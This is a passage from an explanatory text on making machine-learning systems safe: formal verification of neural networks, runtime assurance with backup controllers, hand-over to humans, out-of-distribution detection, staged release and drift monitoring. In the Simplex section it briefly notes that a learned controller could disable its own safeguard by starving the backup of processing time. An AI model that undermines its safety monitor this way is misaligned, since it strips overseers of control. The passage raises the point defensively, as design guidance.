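1. x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
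3. y is therefore at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. h1 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.4, and h2 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.6. These cannot both happen at once, but the intervals don't capture that the two units share an input.

Linear bounds keep some of that record. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Applying this to both units gives

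h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1 = x1 − 0.3

The x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 0.6, h1 + h2 is at most 0.3 and y is at least 0.7. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point plus independent movements, each a fixed direction multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.1e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1e2, where e1 and e2 are those numbers. The verifier writes both units in terms of the same e1 and e2, and also finds that y is at least 0.7.

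To do better, the verifier has to consider separately whether each unit is active. Within each case, y is a simple linear formula:

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 − x1 + x2 | 0.8 |
| Inactive | Active | 2 − x1 − x2 | 0.8 |
| Active | Active | 2 − 2x1 | 0.8 |

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y is at least 0.8 and the specification holds. No better bound is possible, because the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4 gives exactly 0.8. If the specification had required y to be at least 0.85, that input would be a counterexample.

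### Branch and bound, and why the cost grows

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which first calculates a bound that takes little compute and splits a case only if that bound is too weak. In the example, the verifier splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, y = 1 − h2, which is at least 0.8 whether or not h2 is active, so that branch is finished. If h1 is active, the linear bound is still only 0.7, so the verifier splits that branch on h2, for a total of three cases instead of four.

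A verifier can also divide the square of possible inputs into smaller squares. If their sides have length w, interval bounds prove that y is at least 0.8 − w. Sixteen squares with sides of 0.05 are enough to prove the specified bound of 0.75, but proving a bound of 0.79 takes a uniform grid of 400 squares. Dividing each input's range into four parts produces 16 boxes for two inputs and about a million for ten, so this approach suits controllers with a few inputs better than image classifiers with thousands.

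Splitting on units can also make the number of cases grow exponentially. With k uncertain units there can be up to 2^k cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

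Real problems are often much easier than the worst case because many units are stable, meaning they stay active or stay inactive over the whole input set. If x1 were between 0.55 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.45, h1 would always be active and would need no split. A larger input set makes more units unstable. Depth also makes verification harder, because loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges in the next.

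### What verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared verifiers since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a specification and a time limit, and all the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. The other seven competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a family of related questions. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the rest get a proportion of that.

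α,β-CROWN, a tool based on linear bounds and branch and bound, won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT had 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The winner settled 2,575 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

The next year's competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 97% of the winner's score. Specialist tools still matter, though, since SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, settled only 1,551 questions.

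Network size alone says little about how hard a proof is:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions in 2026 | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 units and only five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "turn left", and the system follows the one with the lowest score. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to check such properties, some checks took days and some never finished.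 In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

VGG16 is more than 10,000 times larger, but each question about it concerns only small changes to one image, so the proofs do not cover images in general. The changes may affect anything from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The vision transformers are far smaller, but their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find. Their designers had also removed the questions that simple methods could settle.

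Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network classified 57.2% of images correctly and had proofs for 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had proofs for only 60.3% of images, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of them even with 1,000 seconds for each.

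Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one of them, so practical proofs need a set of texts with some structure that the verifier can exploit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained bounds for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, but they concern attention in its first two layers under small changes around a handful of sample inputs, not what the model will write.

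### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for no answer, and −150 for a wrong one. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15/16 chance (about 94%) of being right. The penalty discourages careless guessing, but anyone relying on a proof would need a stricter standard.

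The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that claims a false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds an input that refutes it. To catch more of these errors, the organisers include networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and neural networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers.

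Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware. In their scoring of the 2025 results, the tools had 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to break the specification outright, and 495 when it could fall short of doing so by up to one millionth. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, which samples the network and so cannot give true proofs, but the count for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. A property that holds only by a tiny margin is therefore poor grounds for a release decision, and a team can use the verifier to prove a margin wider than any plausible rounding error.

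In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the overall winner managed 123. The competition could not determine whether this was a real advance. Kaulen and colleagues had warned that the benchmark might not expose unsound tools, because its designers had removed most of the questions with counterexamples. On another benchmark, where eight of the 72 properties were false, ACT found one valid counterexample and received penalties on the other seven. Without independent confirmation, its perfect score on the vision-transformer benchmark is weak evidence of an advance.

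A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. The organisers of both competitions name this as a long-term goal. Until then, a second verifier built on different code is a useful check. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so each update to the network requires a new proof.

### Controllers in a closed loop

When a network controls a machine, each of the network's outputs affects its next input, so a proof about a single output is not enough. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's commands, calculates every state those commands could lead to, and repeats this for each control step. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next.

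*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such systems. In one benchmark, a car has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead when that car brakes. All four tools proved that it does, each in about three seconds or less. The proofs cover five seconds of driving, one braking command and a narrow range of starting speeds.

CORA and CROWN-Reach each returned 14 proofs and 7 violations, counting variants of the same system separately. One of CORA's proofs, for a cart that balances a pole, required shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width. The proof covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this system is hard to verify because its controller acts so often, 50 times a second for ten seconds.

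Two tools proved that a controller makes a drone reach and hold a given altitude. CROWN-Reach divided the set of starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. A third tool, JuliaReach, could not prove the property for the full set, although the controller appeared correct in its simulations. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. All the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units.

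Training also makes a large difference to verification time. The benchmarks include two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. The developers trained one in the standard way and the other on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

Changing the assumptions about the rest of the control loop can reverse a verification result. In one benchmark, networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verification tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that it stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration. In a pendulum benchmark, three of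 four tools proved that a controller was safe when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth found a violation because it modelled the controller as acting continuously.

An engineer who cannot get a proof for the learned controller may still be able to get one for a simple backup controller that takes over near the limit. The next section covers backup controllers.

### Randomized smoothing

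Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in order to handle networks too large for bound propagation. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has probability p greater than one half, the answer cannot change for any input within a distance

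R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a shift of length d reduces the leading class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the team estimates it by sampling, and the 3/n rule from the previous section applies. If the team picks the leading class from a first batch of noisy copies, and the network assigns that class to all 1,000 copies in a second batch, then p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, R is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. Using 100,000 copies would increase R only to 1.0.

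R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same radius allows a smaller change per value when spread evenly over a larger image. On an image with 3,072 colour values, a radius of 0.69 covers any change of up to about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in every value at once. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, that radius allows a change of about a third of one brightness level in each.

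The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture. However, each certified answer takes thousands of runs, the noise reduces accuracy, and there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a team that certifies it but releases the original network has no guarantee. Some verification tools also accept probabilistic guarantees in order to handle larger networks. NNV, for example, uses conformal prediction for networks that are too large for its exact methods.

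### The specification problem

For many tasks, nobody can write down the property that a proof should establish. For example, no formula defines which scans contain a tumour. Engineers instead prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Such a proof does not show that the answer is correct, because a network that answers "no tumour" for every scan is also perfectly robust.

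Robustness proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of the images that the team chose. The 66.0% figure for CIFAR-10 combines a proof about each image with a count over a test set. To predict how many new images would have the same protection, the team needs the sampling assumptions of the previous section, which covariate shift can violate.

One VNN-COMP benchmark shows how hard it is to specify the set of inputs that matter. It contains small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated several rewordings of each sentence, turned each rewording into a point described by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. The property to prove was that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 2026 the best tools found proofs for 418 boxes and counterexamples in 662. But a point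 in a box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 failures may be harmless. A valid rewording can also lie outside the box, so the 418 proofs do not cover every way of asking the question.

### Guarantees for whole AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of proof from single networks to the effects of an AI system on its surroundings. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification sets limits on those effects, and a verifier produces a certificate that others can check. The result may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

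A small example is a VNN-COMP benchmark on power grids, in which a network proposes settings for generators and known equations for the flow of electricity predict the effects. The specification caps how far those effects may exceed the grid's physical limits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted 6. The approach works here because engineers have good equations for electricity and can say precisely what counts as an overload.

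Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about neural networks will not carry over to the AI risks that people worry about most. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world accurately. Proving that a DNA-printing machine will never make a dangerous virus would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence does in a human body, and biologists have no such model. Dickson adds that even a good model needs measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get in enough detail.

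The objection can be put as a sum:

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong in a way that matters) + P(harm if the model is right)

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if the mathematical model it relies on is accurate. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the bound on the total chance of failure is still about 1%, and more work on the proof cannot meaningfully lower it.

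One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate, allowing a range of behaviours wide enough to include the real one. A vehicle benchmark in ARCH-COMP does this by adding an unknown but bounded disturbance to the acceleration. This works where engineers can justify the range. For biology or human behaviour, a range wide enough to be credible would probably include disasters, and then the verifier could prove nothing useful.

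Supporters can also reply that a guarantee does not have to cover the whole world. For example, proving that a program never reads memory it should not requires only a model of the program and the computer. Dickson's objection is much weaker there because programming languages have exact rules, although hardware faults and mistakes in the specification remain possible. A third reply is that engineers can monitor the model's assumptions after release and stop the system when one fails, but this helps only if they can detect the failure early enough to act.

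The replies make a good case for guarantees about software, hardware and well-understood machines. They do not show that anyone could prove a general-purpose AI system safe in open-ended use, because such a proof would still require a specification of harm and a model of how people respond.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to demonstrate that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains. The plan included funding a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities that the method needed. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting that team because ordinary progress in AI now seemed likely to supply many of those capabilities.

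The programme put more effort into its tools instead. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme would shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

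## Enforcing limits while the system runs

Engineers who cannot prove a learned component safe may still stop its mistakes from causing harm. In runtime assurance, a simple, checked component overrides the learned one when it is about to leave safe limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying it.

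### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose that engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and they give it a time limit. A simple checker then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

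A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Sha's rule allows any command, even a poor one, as long as the backup controller could still keep the machine stable afterward. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the main flight controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

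A standard for drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides the design into four checked parts around the untrusted component:

1. An input manager rejects sensor data that are impossible or inconsistent.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold, which lies inside the real safety limit to leave time for recovery.
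3. A switch passes on either the untrusted component's output or the backup's, as the monitor directs.
4. A recovery function, the backup, keeps the aircraft within the safety limit and returns control when it can.

Under the ASTM standard, the guarantee covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. For example, the guarantee does not cover icing if the monitor can detect it but no recovery function can fly an iced aircraft.

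Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that developers can update the learned component without repeating the safety proof, an advantage over proofs about the network itself. Sha adds that the untrusted component must not be able to corrupt or delay the backup. Otherwise, a learned controller could disable its own safeguard by using up the shared computer's processing time.

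Engineers usually prove the backup controller safe in advance, with methods like those in the previous section. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The backup can then be a neural network too, as long as the system checks the backup's planned commands before relying on them and keeps an earlier checked plan in reserve.

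### When the backup must take over

A monitor that acts only after a limit is broken acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore check whether the car can still stop.

Take a car travelling at v = 20 m/s whose backup brakes at a = 5 m/s² after a reaction time of t = 0.5 s. The distance it needs is

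v × t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The backup must take over at least 50 m from an obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the threshold should be 52 m. This calculation assumes a constant speed during the half-second reaction time. If the learned controller could be accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, the car needs about 57 m, not counting the distance it travels between checks.

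The guarantee also depends on how quickly the car can slow down. On a wet road that halves its deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop, so with a 50 m threshold it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers can set the threshold for the worst road they expect, but the backup will then intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads.

A sensor failure has similar effects. If the sensor first reports the obstacle at 30 m, the car has only 20 m left to brake and again hits it at about 14 m/s. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the monitor never acts and the car hits it at whatever speed the learned controller has chosen. The proof shows only that the car stops for obstacles that the sensor reports in time. To bound how often the sensor misses obstacles, the team has to test it on representative ones and apply the 3/n rule.

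A second sensor helps if it fails on different occasions from the first. Two sensors that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only 1 in a million if their failures were independent. But if fog hides 1 obstacle in 10,000 from both, they will both miss about 100 times as many. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component are prone to such shared faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces them.

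An overcautious rule makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily. At 20 m/s, an ordinary two-second gap puts a car 40 m behind the one in front. A monitor that treated the car in front as a stationary obstacle would brake constantly in normal traffic. To avoid this, the monitor has to allow for that car's speed and make an assumption about how hard that car might brake. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the main controller and the backup.

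### Results from flight

Some F-16 fighter jets have an automatic safety system in which the pilot is the untrusted component. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out during a tight turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

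Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its present state. The prediction gives a safety margin h, which is zero when the manoeuvre would only just keep the aircraft within its limits. The system then blends the two sets of commands:

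command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to take over.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Singletary and colleagues report that the system succeeded in all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the guarantee relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene well above the altitude floor.

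The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a real jet, but weak evidence about how often it would fail. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample of dangerous situations, we could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 19%. A human pilot also gave the commands in every test. The theory applies equally to a learned controller, but it might push against the limits in ways that a test pilot would not.

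### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. A shield checks each action against a safety specification and blocks or replaces any that would violate it. It can do this during training as well as after release.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per move and must never run out of charge away from its charger. It has 10 units left and is 9 moves from the charger. Moving one step further away would leave it with 9 units and 10 moves from the charger. The shield blocks that step, even though the battery would last another nine moves.

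*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield does not depend on how the policy works internally, and in most of the experiments the program learned better with a shield than without one. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. For example, the shield's calculation is wrong if a blocked aisle makes the robot's real route to the charger 12 moves long.

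### Abstention and handing over to a person

Many tasks have no simple backup controller, but a person can take over. A classifier can abstain and pass the case to an expert when its confidence is below a threshold.

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong. If 300 of those errors are among its 1,000 least confident answers, handing those 1,000 scans to experts leaves the classifier with 200 errors in the other 9,000, or 2.2%. If the experts get 10% of their scans wrong, the total falls from 500 errors to 300, but if they get 30% wrong, it stays at 500. In both cases, the 200 errors among the classifier's more confident answers remain.

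A person also needs time to act. A driver who takes five seconds to take control at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time, twice the distance the automatic backup would have needed to stop. People may also stop checking if the system is almost always right. If a model errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, 0.1% of cases go wrong. If the reviewer becomes less attentive and catches only half, 0.5% go wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. Teams can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by mixing in cases with known errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening.

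Hand-over can also fail when too many cases need a person at once. Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the company's filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day. From about 5 pm, requests to remote workers far exceeded their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself.

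CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers cover the whole fleet at any time. If each worker could answer one request from a car per minute and 100 requests arrived per minute, 300 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would wait more than four minutes. Staffing for the average day is not enough when one event can affect hundreds of cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that its cars send fewer of them.

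The blackout also shows how hard it can be to find a safe backup state. Stopping is the usual choice for a car, but CBS News reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so they might have to be cleared in a particular order. A stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a fleet. In 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it injured her further because the car had not recognised where she was.

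An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a system that recommends drug doses may harm a patient by recommending nothing. In such cases, designers need a backup that can continue the task, at least long enough to reach a safe state.

### Detecting inputs outside the operating domain

A system can also hand over when an input looks unlike its training data. Identifying such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors use the trained model itself, and flag an input if the model's confidence in its answer is low or if its internal representation of the input is far from those of the training cases.

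Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier can give an uncertain answer for a blurred photograph of a cat, and a confident one for an aeroplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which never required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. They then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. Given a random dog and a random image of a familiar class, the detector ranked the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

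Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect every kind of outside input from familiar data alone, and they extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). A simplified example shows why. Suppose 10% of a hospital's normal scans are grainy, and we score a detector by the average of two error rates: the share of normal scans it rejects and the share of outside scans it accepts.

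| | Accept grainy scans | Reject grainy scans |
|---|---|---|
| All outside scans are grainy | 50% | 5% |
| No outside scans are grainy | 0% | 5% |

The detector's developers can learn only from normal scans, which are the same in both rows, so they cannot tell which column to choose. Collecting more normal scans won't help. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible under some conditions even when normal and outside inputs never overlap. It is possible under others, such as when outside images differ clearly from normal ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

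Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory is too pessimistic. Several of the impossible cases become possible if the number of training examples needed can vary between problems, rather than one number having to be enough for all of them. But this helps little with a release decision, because a team may not know how many examples its own problem needs.

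Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if outside inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs come from outside, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, so reviewers may soon stop taking them seriously.

When designers can state the limits of the operating domain, checking them directly is more reliable. A landing aid can check the time and the runway, and a robotaxi can check a map of areas without power. But nobody can list every condition in advance. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Detecting a change across many inputs, which the next section covers, is easier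 than judging inputs one at a time.

### Shadow mode

Before giving a new model any control, a team can run it in shadow mode, as in the silent hospital trials described earlier. The model processes live inputs, but current practice still determines what happens.

Shadow mode can reduce the number of cases a team must label to compare two models. Suppose an old and a new model each give yes-or-no answers to 100,000 cases and disagree on 2,000. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the team needs to label only the 2,000 disagreements to learn which model makes fewer errors. If the new model is right in 1,300 of them and the old one in 700, the new model makes 600 fewer errors. The team still doesn't know either model's total error rate, because it hasn't labeled the cases where they agree.

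The main limitation of shadow mode is that the new model's outputs have no effect. If a driving model would have braked but the human driver did not, the recording cannot show what would have happened after braking. Similarly, a silent hospital trial cannot show whether clinicians would follow the model's advice or ignore its alerts.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the team gives the new version a small share of real traffic and widens it only if measurements stay acceptable. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 1,000, to the new version. If the version has a fault that affects 1 request in 1,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in a day is

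1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

After three days the chance is 95%. Rarer faults are likely to get through the early stages:

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 fault in a day | Chance of meeting a 1-in-100,000 fault in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The team can also miss a fault that occurs in the first stage, because an extra wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash. If the old version gets 1% of requests wrong, the new one should make about ten errors in the first stage's 1,000 requests a day, and a fault that adds one more is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise from 1% to 1.1%, with a 5% false alarm rate, the team needs about 63,000 requests, which would take two months at 1% of traffic.

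The calculations assume that the 1% is a random sample. If the first stage covers only one hospital or one language, the team could miss a fault that affects other hospitals or languages, however long it waits. Some faults also appear only at full scale. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The backlog arose only when a large blackout affected a large fleet.

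Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement crosses a set limit, without waiting for someone to decide. The team has to keep the old version and its data formats ready to use, and should test the switch before it is needed. The trigger must be something the team can measure quickly, such as crashes, response times or complaints, rather than an error rate whose labels take months to arrive. A rollback cannot undo actions already taken, such as payments sent or drugs given, and the old version may also perform badly if the problem comes from a change in the inputs.

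## Measuring drift in the deployed system

Once a new version handles all the traffic, the team needs to know whether it is still working well. The error rate measures this directly, but computing it requires labels. A lender whose model predicts whether a customer will miss three payments within 12 months may have to wait a year for the labels. In the meantime, it can check whether this month's applicants resemble the ones it used to build the model. Most drift alarms come from comparisons like this.

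### What monitoring products record

Monitoring products keep several kinds of record, which become available at different times. For the lender, they might look like this:

| Record | Example | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times and failed requests | At once |
| Data quality | Share of applications with no income entered | At once |
| Input distributions | Share of applicants in each income band | After enough applications |
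| Predictions | Average predicted probability of default | After enough applications |
| Outcomes | Customers who missed three payments | Up to 12 months later |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of monitoring, excluding those on language models. The most frequently mentioned tools were Prometheus and Grafana, which collect and display measurements such as response times, and Evidently and MLflow, which track the model and its data. Machine-learning products often do not monitor servers and networks, so teams add a separate tool for them.

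Data-quality checks are the simplest and often the most informative. If the share of applications without an income jumps from 2% to 30% overnight, an engineer knows which field to look at. Similarly, a falling count of recognised troponin tests at the Mayo Clinic pointed to the laboratory's new code.

Predictions are also available immediately, but their average can hide a change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn that two characteristics of a lender's customers can shift at once, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it. The shifts cancel out, so an analyst who looks only at the average concludes that nothing has changed.

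A fault can also start outside the part of the system that a monitoring product covers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that monitoring concentrates on the step from prepared input to model output. It found no source that covered the whole system, from incoming data to the business that uses the predictions. For language models and agents, products also record traces of intermediate steps, which a later section discusses.

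### From a record to an alarm

To turn these records into a drift alarm, a team makes four choices. AWS's *MLPERF06-BP03 Evaluate data drift*, guidance for users of Amazon's cloud service, goes through much the same steps:

1. Choose a reference window, such as the training data or an earlier period in which the model did well.
2. Choose a live window, such as yesterday's cases.
3. Calculate a statistic that measures the difference between the two windows.
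4. Send an alert if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

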